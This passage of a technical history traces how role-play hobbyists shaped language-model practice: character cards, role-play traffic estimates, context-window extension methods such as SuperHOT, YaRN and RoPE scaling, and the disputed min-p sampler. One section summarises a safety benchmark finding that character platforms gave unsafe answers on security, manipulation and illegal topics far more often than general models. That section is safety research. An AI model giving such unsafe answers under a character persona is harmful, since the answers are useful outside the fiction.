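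Direct reuse of the character card is easier to establish, though the known examples are close to the hobby. The AI-companion project Airi stores its companions' settings in an extended Version 3 card, according to Airi's *Character settings*. The command-line chat program chabeau reads Version 2 cards. Hobbyists therefore popularised the card among makers of chat and companion software, but there is no comparable evidence that they did so among the large AI companies.

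AI Dungeon players may have given a base model the role of a helpful AI well before Anthropic published a paper proposing an assistant character of this kind in 2021. The game let players write their own opening scenarios from December 2019. One player recalls a popular scenario that set up the role at the top of the page by introducing a conversation between a human and an advanced AI that was friendly and very helpful.

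The evidence is weaker than for the arithmetic trick, which is documented in dated posts from July 2020. The player first wrote such a scenario in the summer of 2020, but the account of how popular the idea was comes from memory. The players may have anticipated writing a description for a base model to continue, which differs from training a model to keep to the role without one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's researchers got the idea from them, and anyone who wants answers from a program that continues text might think of writing the start of a helpful conversation.

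Role-play software treats the assistant as just another character. The example persona in Pygmalion 7B's documentation is called "Assistant" and is described as a highly intelligent language model trained to comply with requests. When someone starts chatting in SillyTavern without choosing a character card, the program creates a blank one, also named "Assistant".

### How much role-play there is now

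The finding that role-play accounts for about 52% of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, the model-routing service, depends on how the service sorts requests. *State of AI* explains that a Google classifier labelled about 0.25% of prompts, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each. In a card-based program, that text is often the card itself, so role-play should be easy to spot, but the label is weak evidence of what happened later in the chat. The category also includes everything the classifier marks as adult content. Measuring traffic in tokens is also awkward because the program sends the card and the recent history again with every message, so the same paragraph of a story can count dozens of times.

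The trend within role-play is more informative than the total. In May 2025 closed models handled about 70% of role-play tokens on OpenRouter. By the autumn their share had dropped to 42%, while open models from outside China had risen from 22% to 43%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese open models. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate for role-play as a whole. If open models carried 30% of all tokens and 52% of that was role-play, open-model role-play made up about 16% of traffic. Closed models carried a further 42% of role-play, so the total would be

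0.156 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.27,

or about a quarter of everything on the service. The inputs come from slightly different periods, so this is only an approximation.

That share has probably fallen since, because other uses have grown fast. Asplund (2026) reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that OpenRouter was handling about 250 trillion tokens a month by mid-2026. Janitor AI leads OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* (2026), ahead of SillyTavern, with 31.2 billion tokens over an unstated period. Even if that were a single day's use, it would come to less than 1 trillion tokens a month, or about 0.4% of OpenRouter's total. Other role-play apps would add to this, including those the ranking omits because they have not agreed to public tracking, but together they would have to use many times as many tokens as Janitor AI for the share to reach a quarter.

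OpenRouter's *SillyTavern* page also shows which models card users now choose. In one month of late 2026, the ten most popular models together handled 245 billion tokens. Seven of them, which handled about 70% of those tokens, came from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi. The other three came from Google and Anthropic. All ten are general-purpose models, and none is a hobbyist's role-play model like Pygmalion. At least among people who pay for access through OpenRouter, character cards have outlasted the models that volunteers trained to go with them. These figures exclude people who run smaller models at home, who are the most likely to use a hobbyist's fine-tune.

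Most people who chat with fictional characters have probably never opened SillyTavern. Lee and Joseph cite more than 20 million monthly users for Character.AI in October 2024, who spent over an hour a day there on average. More than half of users were 24 or younger. In November 2025, after a lawsuit blamed the service for the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, the company barred minors from open-ended chat.

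Lee and Joseph collected 2.1 million English greetings from characters on the site. By a conservative count, about a quarter of the characters belonged to an existing fictional world or fandom. Only 33% had a long description and only 4% had a full definition, though the 4% may be too low because creators do not always make definitions public. Most creators seem to write a greeting and let the model improvise the rest. Elaborate cards with their own lorebooks are made by specialists. The sample began with creators on the front page and spread through the accounts they followed, so it may miss people who make characters only for themselves.

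In a 2026 study, *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested 16 AI character platforms. Character.AI and Janitor AI each had over 100 million visits a month, and the other 14 had about 119 million combined. On each platform, the researchers put 5,000 questions from a standard safety test to 100 popular characters, and the same 5,000 to another 100 chosen at random. They asked each question twice in a fresh chat, and an automated judge scored the combined answers. On average, the judge rated 65.1% of the platforms' answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. LoveScape had the lowest unsafe rate of the platforms, at just under 39%, while every general-purpose model was below 25%.

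Some of this gap is to be expected in fiction. The researchers acknowledge that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth, and a villain who answers in character may fail the test while doing what the user wanted. They excluded sexual content from the score for characters meant to produce it. But fiction is a poor excuse for some of the other results. The services did worst on questions about security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, where a detailed answer could be just as useful outside the story. Characters not supposed to produce adult content did so in response to 46% of the questions designed to elicit it.

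The comparison cannot separate the effect of the character from that of the model, because most services run their own models, often fine-tuned to be less restricted, and the general-purpose models answered without playing a character. A better test would give the same model the same questions with and without a card. Still, characters on the same service differed by more than chance would produce, which suggests that safety depends on the character's text as well as the model. Popular characters also gave more unsafe answers than random ones on 13 of the 16 services, a statistically significant difference on eight of them. Making characters safer might therefore make the most popular ones less appealing, which could explain why so few characters refuse.

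## Longer context windows and a model for erotic fiction, 2023

Card writers had to save space because early open-weight models had a short context window, which is the most text a model can use to compute the next token. In Meta's first LLaMA models it was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, enough for a long character card and about three exchanges. After that, the program had to leave out the oldest messages, including the start of the plot.

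A pseudonymous hobbyist called kaiokendev, who was training a model for erotic fiction, found that LLaMA's writing broke down rapidly after about 2,200 tokens and that the model could seldom complete a sentence after 2,600. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) report in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* that fine-tuning on longer text at Meta, for more than 10,000 batches, raised the usable window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

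### Positions as angles

The difficulty comes from how LLaMA encodes the order of words. For every token, the model computes a query and a key, each a list of numbers (128 in LLaMA 7B). The better one token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more the earlier token influences what the model computes next. This matching doesn't depend on where the tokens are, so LLaMA adds position information with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a method Jianlin Su and colleagues published in 2021.

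RoPE treats the 128 numbers as 64 pairs, and each pair as a point on a flat surface. For the token at position *m*, it turns pair number *i* around the centre by the angle

*m* · θᵢ, where θᵢ = *b*^(−2*i*/*d*).

Here *d* is 128, *i* runs from 0 to 63, and *b*, the base, is 10,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and completes a full turn every 6.3 tokens. Pair 63 takes about 54,400 tokens. The fast pairs separate neighbouring tokens, and the slow pairs separate distant parts of the text. When the model matches a query with a key, only the difference between their angles counts, so the result depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

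Over 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair turns by less than 14 degrees. At position 8,000 it would reach 53 degrees, an angle that did not occur in training. The score for the match between two tokens is a sum of 64 waves, and training constrains that sum only over the distances in the training text. In an example fitted by Chen and colleagues, the score stayed roughly between −1 and 1 within the trained range but rose above 8,000 outside it.

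### SuperHOT and the factor of a quarter

The model kaiokendev was training was called SuperHOT. Its documentation, *SuperHOT Prototype 2 w/ 4-8K Context*, describes it as an "NSFW focused LoRA", a small add-on for LLaMA trained on material that is not safe for work. Readers of a long story notice when the prose becomes incoherent at the same point every time, which a test of short questions cannot detect.

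Several of kaiokendev's first attempts failed, including spacing the positions at random, shifting them all and changing the attention formula. In one attempt, a story about people watching a sunset turned within about 320 tokens into an endless list of journals and the number 1. Another experiment hid all but the nearest tokens from the model. This should have kept every distance within the trained range, but the model still broke down past its limit.

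The breakthrough came from a talk by Ofir Press, a researcher who had worked on the same problem. Press suspected that models memorise the particular positions they see in training and never learn a general rule about distance. If so, it might be better to keep every token inside the range the model had memorised. When kaiokendev restarted the count after position 2,048, LLaMA stayed coherent well beyond 3,000 tokens, though it wrote gibberish around each restart. Giving each block of four tokens the same position worked better still. The final version multiplied every position by 0.25, which took one line of code:

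8,000 × 0.25 = 2,000.

Multiplying each position by a quarter turns position 8,001 into 2,000.25. The model was never trained on fractional positions, but this one lies between two that it was trained on. kaiokendev chose a quarter casually, after noticing that OpenAI kept enlarging its own context windows by a factor of four.

The change partly worked without training, but the results were poor until the model had adjusted to it. SuperHOT's training set had only 1,200 samples. About 400 were longer than 2,048 tokens, and the longest had about 4,000. In kaiokendev's tests the model worked up to about 6,000 tokens, and the documentation assumes it will work up to 8,192. At that length, a 1,000-token character description leaves room for about 20 exchanges instead of three.

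### Meta's paper in the same week

The dated notes in kaiokendev's write-up begin on 23 June 2023. On 27 June, kaiokendev added that Meta's researchers had found the same property, and recommended their paper for its fuller experiments. Chen and colleagues write that they learned of the SuperHOT post just before releasing the paper. They call it concurrent work and mention that other hobbyists had already taken up the method on Reddit. The hobbyist's version was therefore public first, but probably by no more than a couple of weeks.

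Neither side seems to have copied the other, and both describe their discoveries as independent. Meta could extend one small model in a few hours on 128 data-centre processors, so the timing alone does not rule out copying. But the paper also covers four sizes of LLaMA, several kinds of test and a mathematical proof, which is a lot to produce in response to a blog post.

The Meta team called the method Position Interpolation and measured it with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts real text (lower is better). On a collection of books, the original LLaMA 7B scored 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at every greater length the team tested. Fine-tuning on longer text without changing the positions gave 7.69 at 8,192 tokens. Fine-tuning with compressed positions gave 6.95 at that length, with a tenth as many training steps. This was better than the original model's score at 2,048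 tokens, so the model was using the extra text to improve its predictions. The researchers extended the window as far as 32,768 tokens, but the extended models did slightly worse on some tests within the original window.

They also proved a limit on how far attention scores can stray between trained positions, about 600 times lower than the known limit for positions outside the trained range. Both limits describe worst cases, so the proof does not mean that a model with compressed positions is 600 times better, but it helps explain why so little training was enough.

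### The correction posted on Reddit

Compressing every position equally makes it harder for the model to tell neighbouring words apart, and their order matters a great deal in language. Pair 0 used to turn by 57 degrees from one token to the next, and the model learned to rely on that angle. After compression, the pair turns by only 14 degrees.

Soon after Meta's paper appeared, a Reddit user called bloc97 pointed this out in *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. NTK stands for "neural tangent kernel", a theory of how neural networks learn. One of its results is that networks struggle to learn fine detail when their inputs contain no fast-changing signals, and equal compression slows those signals down.

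The remedy was to leave the positions alone and change the base, so that slow pairs slow down more than fast ones. To extend the window by a factor *s*, the slowest pair should turn *s* times more slowly, as it would under Position Interpolation. For that pair 2*i* is *d* − 2, so the new base *b*′ must satisfy

*b*′^((*d*−2)/*d*) = *s* · *b*^((*d*−2)/*d*),

which gives

*b*′ = *b* · *s*^(*d*/(*d*−2)).

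With *s* = 4 and *d* = 128, the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. Pair 0 does not change, because any base raised to the power of zero is 1. The table shows the number of tokens per full turn for three pairs.

| Pair | Original LLaMA | Positions × 0.25 | Base of 40,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 32 (middle) | 628 | 2,513 | about 1,270 |
| 63 (slowest) | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

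With the new base, neighboring tokens still differ by 57 degrees in the fastest pair, even at position 8,000, while the slowest pair stays within its trained range. LLaMA 7B could now process 4,096 tokens with little loss and no fine-tuning. To demonstrate the method, bloc97 gave a 30-billion-parameter model most of the text of Meta's paper, about 6,200 tokens, and asked questions about it. The model correctly answered that the researchers had trained for 1,000 steps but garbled the factor of 600, which bloc97 also misread, as a limit on how far positions can be compressed. Another hobbyist put the password "six pancakes" before 5,900 tokens of random characters, and the model found it. With equal compression, the same test had worked only up to about 2,200 tokens.

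According to the post, bloc97 derived the formula "during lunch" and could not afford to test it with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning turned out to be the formula's weak point, because the pairs between the middle and the slowest do not slow down enough. Pair 48, for instance, covers 117 degrees over LLaMA's original window, but with the new base it reaches 163 degrees by position 8,192, well outside the range covered in training. Users therefore had to set the factor higher than the extension they wanted. The group that later developed the idea found that models fine-tuned with the formula predicted long texts less well than those fine-tuned with Meta's simpler method.

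### YaRN

Two further fixes came from the same circle. The first, which bloc97 posted as a proposed code change on GitHub, treats each pair according to how many turns it completes within the original window, which is 2,048 tokens for LLaMA. Of LLaMA's 64 pairs, the 17 that complete more than 32 turns keep their original speed, the 23 that complete less than one slow down by the full factor, and the 24 in between get a mixture of the two.

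The other fix, from a Reddit user called emozilla, increases the factor as the text gets longer. A fixed factor of four makes the model slightly worse even in short chats that don't need it. The method from emozilla leaves positions unchanged until the text passes the original limit, then stretches them only as far as necessary. This suits role-play, where every session starts short and some continue for weeks.

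*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) combined the treatment by pairs with a small adjustment that gives more weight to the model's best matches as the window grows. The name stands for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method". Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle were apparently bloc97 and emozilla, since their contact addresses on the paper begin with "bloc" and "emozilla". By then both worked at Nous Research, a group that develops open models. Their co-authors included Honglu Fan of the University of Geneva and the research group EleutherAI.

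The YaRN paper reports that its method needs 10 times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier methods. The figure for steps matches the 400 used for YaRN and the 1,000 that Meta's researchers used for Position Interpolation. The saving in tokens depends on the comparison. By the settings in the two papers, extending a model's context window to 32,768 tokens took about 4.3 billion training tokens with Position Interpolation and 0.84 billion with YaRN, a fivefold saving.

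YaRN extended LLaMA 7B's context window to about 32,000 tokens in 128 processor-hours. Meta's method had taken 640 processor-hours to reach half that length. At $2 per processor-hour, the rental price that the Olmo 3 team assumed, the cost falls from $1,280 to $256, which a determined hobbyist could afford.

Peng and colleagues' results do not quite support their conclusion that YaRN has "no downsides". LLaMA 7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 35.7% to 30.0% after they used YaRN to extend its context window sixteenfold. Position Interpolation did worse, with 25.9%, hardly better than guessing among the four options. But YaRN's predecessor, which lacks the adjustment to attention, did better, with 32.7%. The losses were smaller for the newer Llama 2, whose 7-billion-parameter version dropped from 43.8% to 42.5%.

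### From home computers to the laboratories

Home users could soon try the new methods. The developers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, added settings for both the scale and the base of RoPE. In *llama*, a proposed change to the program, cebtenzzre (2023) noted the release of the YaRN paper on 31 August and renamed the change after YaRN five days later. The discussion includes comments from bloc97.

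By the time the YaRN paper came out, Alibaba's Qwen 7B already used the version whose factor grows with the length of the text. Meta's programming model Code Llama, released that August, also changed the base. Peng and colleagues treat this as bloc97's method under another name, but it is not clear that Meta took it from Reddit. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023), in *Code Llama*, present it as a variation on Position Interpolation, for which they cite colleagues at Meta. They trained on texts four times as long as Llama 2's window, for which bloc97's formula gives a base of about 40,900. They used 1,000,000, so they did not simply apply the formula, though they may have got the general idea from the post.

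The use of YaRN itself is easier to trace, because developers name it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it in 2024 to give DeepSeek-V2 a window of 128,000 tokens. OpenAI, whose rules had driven many players away from AI Dungeon in 2021, used it in its gpt-oss models of August 2025 to reach 131,072 tokens, 64 times LLaMA's original limit. OpenAI's first known use of YaRN came about 23 months after the paper, though it may have used the method earlier in models it does not describe.

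Developers have also become more selective about where they apply YaRN. In gpt-oss, half the layers look back only 128 tokens, so they never deal with long distances, and OpenAI applied YaRN only to the others. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach in Mellum 2, a model whose window the software company JetBrains extended from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. The report traces the idea of treating layers differently to Google's Gemma 3, which used Position Interpolation. Google was still using this simpler method, which kaiokendev and Meta had found, well after YaRN appeared.

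Critics object that stretching the window does not make a model equally good at every length. According to *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026), DeepSeek-V2 has an effective base of about 400,000 but would need more than 3 million for its window to be stable. The paper attributes the model's reported weaknesses on long texts to this shortfall, which is plausible, but the explanation came after the weaknesses were known.

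In one test in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with ordinary YaRN scored 89.1 on the shortest texts but only 44.1 on the longest, which were longer than those it was trained on. A modified version of YaRN raised the score on the longest texts to 68.8. A role-player with a very long chat may therefore find that the model accepts all of it but makes poor use of the early parts.

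Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* goes further and removes the position signal after pretraining, then briefly trains the model again so it can adapt. The company argues that all methods that rescale RoPE distort how a model matches words by meaning, because they compress the slow pairs.

For the largest models, the main obstacle is now the computation and memory needed to process long texts. DeepSeek (2026) gives its V4 models a window of one million tokens, nearly 500 times LLaMA's, and attributes this largely to a new form of attention that stores much less about each earlier token. Such a change requires pretraining a new model, which hobbyists cannot afford.

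### How much credit the hobbyists deserve

Longer context is the best documented case of hobbyists being credited by name in the research literature. Peng and colleagues cite kaiokendev, bloc97 and emozilla by username, with links to Reddit posts and a page of notes. *PoSE* (2023), a paper on another way of extending the window, credits kaiokendev with equal compression. EleutherAI credits both kaiokendev and Meta's researchers with it in its explanation of these methods. The citations of bloc97 and emozilla are weaker evidence, because the two were citing themselves. The acknowledgement from Meta's team is the strongest evidence, because the team had no connection with the hobby and some reason to present the discovery as theirs alone.

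kaiokendev originated position compression, judging by the earliest dated public version. However, Meta would have published the method in the same month if SuperHOT had never existed, so the hobbyist's earlier release made little difference to whether laboratories got it. The case for hobbyists' influence is stronger with YaRN, whose main parts first appeared in their posts and which OpenAI and others adopted by name.

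Those hobbyists were not necessarily role-players. The post by bloc97 does not mention fiction, and its tests used government reports and a research paper. The first step came from work on erotic fiction, which bloc97 read about and built on. Meta's paper, which bloc97 had also read, might have prompted the same correction, but the post thanks only the people behind SuperHOT, for the "hard work that inspired me".

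## Sampler settings and the dispute over min-p, 2023 to 2025

A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and a sampler picks the token from them. People who run models at home can change the sampler with a few sliders, without training the model. In 2023 hobbyists began spreading a sampler called min-p. It reached a leading machine-learning conference within 18 months, and researchers then disputed whether it improved anything.

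### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The best-known setting is temperature. The program divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature, *T*, before converting the scores to probabilities, as *llm sampling parameters guide* (2025) explains. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens even more, and higher ones bring the probabilities closer together.

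The table's example comes from *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that presented min-p to researchers. The model has to complete a sentence saying that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The figures are percentages at a temperature of 3, rounded to whole numbers, and the last row is the remainder.

| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 3 | Temperature 3 with top-p 0.9 | Temperature 3 with min-p 0.1 |
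|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | 98.3 | 34 | 38 | 81 |
| sunlight | 1.3 | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| water | 0.1 | 3 | 4 | removed |
| sunshine | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | removed |
| a | 0.05 | 3 | 3 | removed |
| moisture | 0.05 | 3 | 3 | removed |
| all others | about 0.1 | 46 | 40 | removed |

At a temperature of 1, "light" is about 76 times as likely as "sunlight". Raising the temperature to 3 reduces this ratio to its cube root, about 4.2. The tokens in the last row together go from about 0.1% of the probability to nearly half, and few of them make sense in the sentence.

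Most samplers therefore discard unlikely tokens before picking one. Top-k keeps a fixed number, such as the 40 most likely, which is too many for the rainbow example and perhaps too few for the name of a new character. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. The number of tokens kept therefore varies with the sentence, but at high temperatures it includes many poor ones. In the table, about 40% of picks still come from the last row.

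Top-p can also remove too much. If one token has a probability of 90.1% and the next has 9%, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only the first. This example comes from *Min P style sampling* (kalomaze, 2023), a request to Hugging Face by the pseudonymous hobbyist who devised min-p.

These faults matter more in long fiction than in short answers. Suppose that 1 token in 1,000 is nonsense. The chance of at least one in a 300-token reply is

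1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26,

and a chat with 20 such replies will contain about six. Each mistake also becomes part of the text that the model continues. NovelAI's *Kevin's Sampling Laboratory* tells writers to fix or delete errors, because a model that reads poor writing produces more of it.

A low temperature avoids most nonsense but makes the prose repetitive and generic, and the repeated phrases then become part of the model's input. The anonymous hobby guide *Samplers Settings and You* recommends raising the temperature to break such patterns. Role-players therefore had a reason to want high temperatures that someone asking for a recipe or a line of code did not, and they needed a sampler that kept the text coherent at those temperatures.

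### How min-p sets its cut-off

Min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least a chosen fraction, *p*_base, of the likeliest token's probability:

*p* ≥ *p*_base × *p*_max.

With *p*_base = 0.05, a model that gives its first choice a probability of 0.9 has a cut-off of

0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045,

so at most two other tokens can survive alongside it. If the first choice has a probability of only 0.1, the cut-off falls to

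0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005,

and dozens of tokens may qualify. A confident model gets little freedom and an uncertain one gets a lot.

Programs usually apply the temperature before min-p, which loosens the cut-off. Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/*T*, so a token is kept if its original probability was at least *p*_base^*T* times that of the top token. At a temperature of 3, a *p*_base of 0.1 keeps tokens as little as a thousandth as likely as the top one, and a *p*_base of 0.05 keeps tokens as little as an eight-thousandth as likely. In the rainbow example, the 0.05 setting would allow "moisture" back in. Min-p therefore makes high temperatures safer but can still fail at them, and it fails at a lower temperature when *p*_base is smaller.

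### From hobby programs to a conference

Several programs for home users already had min-p when kalomaze asked Hugging Face, on 23 November 2023, to add it to the Transformers code library. One was llama.cpp, for which kalomaze, Gerganov and cebtenzzre wrote the code change *samplers : Min-P sampler implementation*. The change turned min-p on by default, at 0.05, so anyone who left the settings alone used it. A week after the request, kalomaze also listed vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, as having min-p.

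Hugging Face was harder to persuade. kalomaze wrote that min-p "subjectively seems to improve results across the board". João Gante, a maintainer of Transformers, replied that the library already had three samplers that adapt to the model's confidence, all backed by papers, and that adoption by other projects did not make a technique good. Gante suggested a blind test of human preferences with more than 1,000 comparisons and offered the computing power to run it. One user complained that Hugging Face was making hobbyists prove "what the community already knows".

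In April 2024 Minh Nguyen, who was writing a paper on min-p with kalomaze, posted scores on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The first scores used a *p*_base of 0.9, which keeps only tokens almost as likely as the most likely one, so the model nearly always picks that token and the temperature hardly matters. Gante nevertheless accepted these scores as the sort of evidence the library needed and agreed to add min-p. Nguyen then reported that people on the SillyTavern Discord server preferred settings of 0.05 and 0.1, and posted new results in which min-p's lead was smaller but still clear. Transformers gained min-p on 9 May 2024, less than six months after the request, although the large blind test had not taken place.

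Nguyen and colleagues credit Andrew Baker, the paper's second author, with coming up with min-p and sharing it with hobbyists. Baker is almost certainly kalomaze, because Nguyen called the paper "kalomaze's research paper" in the Hugging Face discussion. According to the acknowledgements, the project began as a test of whether small open models could write diverse and interesting stories.

The rule was not entirely new. Contrastive decoding, a method described in an October 2022 paper, compares a strong model with a weak one, and one of its steps already discarded tokens below a fixed fraction of the top probability. kalomaze seems to have been the first to offer the rule as a sampler in its own right, and hobbyists clearly popularised it. Researchers have since used it too. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 study that generated training data for AI agents with min-p at a temperature of 1.5.

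### The evidence for min-p

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2025 for an oral presentation, which only a small share of submissions receive. The paper reports results from standard benchmarks, ratings by people and ratings by another AI model.

The benchmark results for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, show min-p's strengths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

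| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| 1.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 26.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 |

Accuracy falls sharply with top-p as the temperature rises, and more slowly with min-p. At a temperature of 3, the model still gives valid answers on GPQA with min-p, but they are no more accurate than random guessing, which would score 25%. On GSM8K, both samplers do best at the lowest temperature in the table. Always picking the likeliest token scores 39.4%, so someone who only wants correct math answers has no reason to raise the temperature.

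Fifty-four people rated stories by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. Everyone rated the same three short samples for each combination of settings. In the final version of the paper, min-p's average is higher than top-p's in all 12 comparisons. Half of these used a top-p of 0.1, which keeps only the few tokens needed to reach 10% of the probability, and often just one. Such a low setting tends to produce similar stories, and readers gave these about 2 out of 10 for diversity.

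For the AI ratings, GPT-4 Turbo compared each story with one written at a temperature of 1 without any cut-off, so a score of 50% means no difference. The best min-p setting won 56.5% of the time, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. In a repeat with the same settings but a different random seed, it won 52.9% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

### What the re-analysis found

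In June 2025, *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, argued that none of the evidence in the original min-p paper supported its claims. In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer (2025) explains that the project began with a friend at Stanford who liked min-p and spent three months trying to improve on it. The friend concluded that all samplers were roughly the same and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

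Their first objection concerns the human ratings. The version that the conference's reviewers read left out plain sampling, which uses temperature alone, although the 54 people had rated it and it made up a third of the scores. The original analysis had also pooled every setting into a single statistical test, so the poor top-p of 0.1 lowered top-p's overall average. Schaeffer and colleagues put that setting aside and ran 12 separate tests of min-p against the other two samplers. Five favoured min-p at the usual 5% threshold. With 12 independent tests, however, the chance of at least one false positive is

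1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46,

and after a standard correction for this only one result survived: min-p's better quality than plain sampling at a temperature of 3. When Schaeffer and colleagues read the participants' written comments, they found that more people preferred plain sampling than min-p.

The correction they used is strict, and a test with about 50 people can easily miss a small difference. Min-p had the highest average in all 12 of those comparisons, though some gaps were less than a tenth of a point. The ratings are equally consistent with a small advantage and with no advantage, so they do not justify the paper's original claim that min-p was consistently better.

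Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is that the benchmarks compared the samplers at fixed temperatures instead of at each sampler's best settings. They ran GSM8K on nine models, each in a base and a fine-tuned version, with 31 temperatures, three random seeds, and six settings for each sampler that has a setting of its own besides temperature. They then compared the best scores a user could get from each sampler by trying the same number of settings. For 15 of the 18 models the choice of sampler made little difference, and for the other three top-p did better. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the prompts had a format meant only for Llama models. A second run with standard prompts gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better for two of Google's Gemma models.

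This test is fair for someone who wants the best maths score, because they can lower the temperature, but it is less relevant to a role-player who has raised it on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures, but add that absolute performance there is much worse.

The third objection is to the AI ratings. The reviewed version did not name the model that wrote the stories or the one that judged them, and it compared each sampler with a common baseline instead of comparing min-p with top-p directly. Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, which gave min-p more chances of a lucky result. They also reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01% instead of 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% instead of 50.43%). Both choices favoured min-p, though the differences are much smaller than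 the margin of error and hardly change the result. The final version gives the higher score for top-p and names the models.

### The second human study

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a new study. They had discovered that Transformers applied temperature after removing unlikely tokens, which protected every sampler that removes any. They switched to vLLM, which applies it before. They also replaced the top-p of 0.1 with more usual values, gave people one complete story per setting in place of three short samples, and told them to penalise incoherence. Participants in the first study had given a garbled passage about ice sculptures 7 or 8 out of 10. The new average scores for quality were:

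| Temperature | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 7.57 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 7.37 | 7.50 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 5.80 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

Min-p still produces coherent text at temperatures where top-p produces gibberish, and it fails at lower temperatures with a setting of 0.05 than with 0.1, as expected from how the cut-off is calculated. Schaeffer and colleagues see the study as further evidence against min-p, because min-p has a large advantage only where it scores lower than a user could get with ordinary settings. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 scored 7.43 in one group of stories and 7.20 in the other, close to min-p's best.

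Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the paper's average diversity score for min-p at 0.05 and a temperature of 2. The paper reports 7.80, but they calculate 5.80 from the published data. A score of 7.80 would be the highest for diversity in the study and would support the claim that min-p lets a writer give up some quality for more variety. At 5.80, the setting is worse than plain sampling in both quality and diversity.

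Another weakness of the study is that each score depends on a single story. Top-p's score dropped from 7.37 to 1.37 when its setting rose from 0.9 to 0.95 at the same temperature. Some of that drop may be a real effect of the setting, and some may be due to one unlucky token near the start of a story. Settling this would take more stories at each setting rather than more readers.

### What the adoption figures measured

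The fourth objection was about min-p's popularity. The reviewed paper claimed that more than 54,000 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, used min-p, and that these projects had 1.1 million stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of eight leading language-model projects and got only 453,000. The paper's figures had come from a search for terms such as "min_p", which also returned a lot of unrelated code. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew both figures.

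By then the claim had influenced the reviewers, who had clearly treated it as evidence of quality. Three of the four had praised min-p's adoption, as had the area chair, who oversees the reviews and recommends a decision. The chair quoted one reviewer's remark that the use in 54,000 repositories "alone is very impressive", and also credited min-p with a significant advantage at low temperatures, where the paper reports almost none. The submission received the 18th-highest score at the conference, though nobody can tell what it would have scored without the adoption figures.

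The final version of the min-p paper lists 12 projects that offer min-p, with a combined 668,000 GitHub stars as of May 2025. Transformers and Ollama, a program for running models at home, account for 285,000 of these. Schaeffer and colleagues object that people star these projects for many reasons, and compare the claim to publishing a book and taking credit for the whole library. A narrower search by Nguyen and colleagues found over 13,000 code files that mention min-p next to other sampler settings. The count is better evidence of use, though it includes files that only list the option.

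Min-p spread because it takes a few lines of code, has one easily understood setting and was on by default in llama.cpp. Users also liked it. In February 2024 aikitoria, in *Feature Request*, asked the chip-maker NVIDIA to support it because it gave much more useful results, "or at least feels like it does". But wide adoption is poor evidence that min-p produces better stories than the alternatives. Gante had told kalomaze that eta sampling beat top-p in a blind test with 294 comparisons, but that hardly anyone used it.

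### Later comparisons

Most later work comes from people promoting a rival method. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) accepts that min-p beats top-p at high temperatures on tasks that need both variety and correctness, but criticises it for basing its cut-off only on the top token's probability. If the most likely token has a probability of 40%, the remaining 60% may belong mainly to one good alternative or be spread across thousands of poor ones. Min-p sets the same cut-off in both cases, although the model's output is much less certain in the second.

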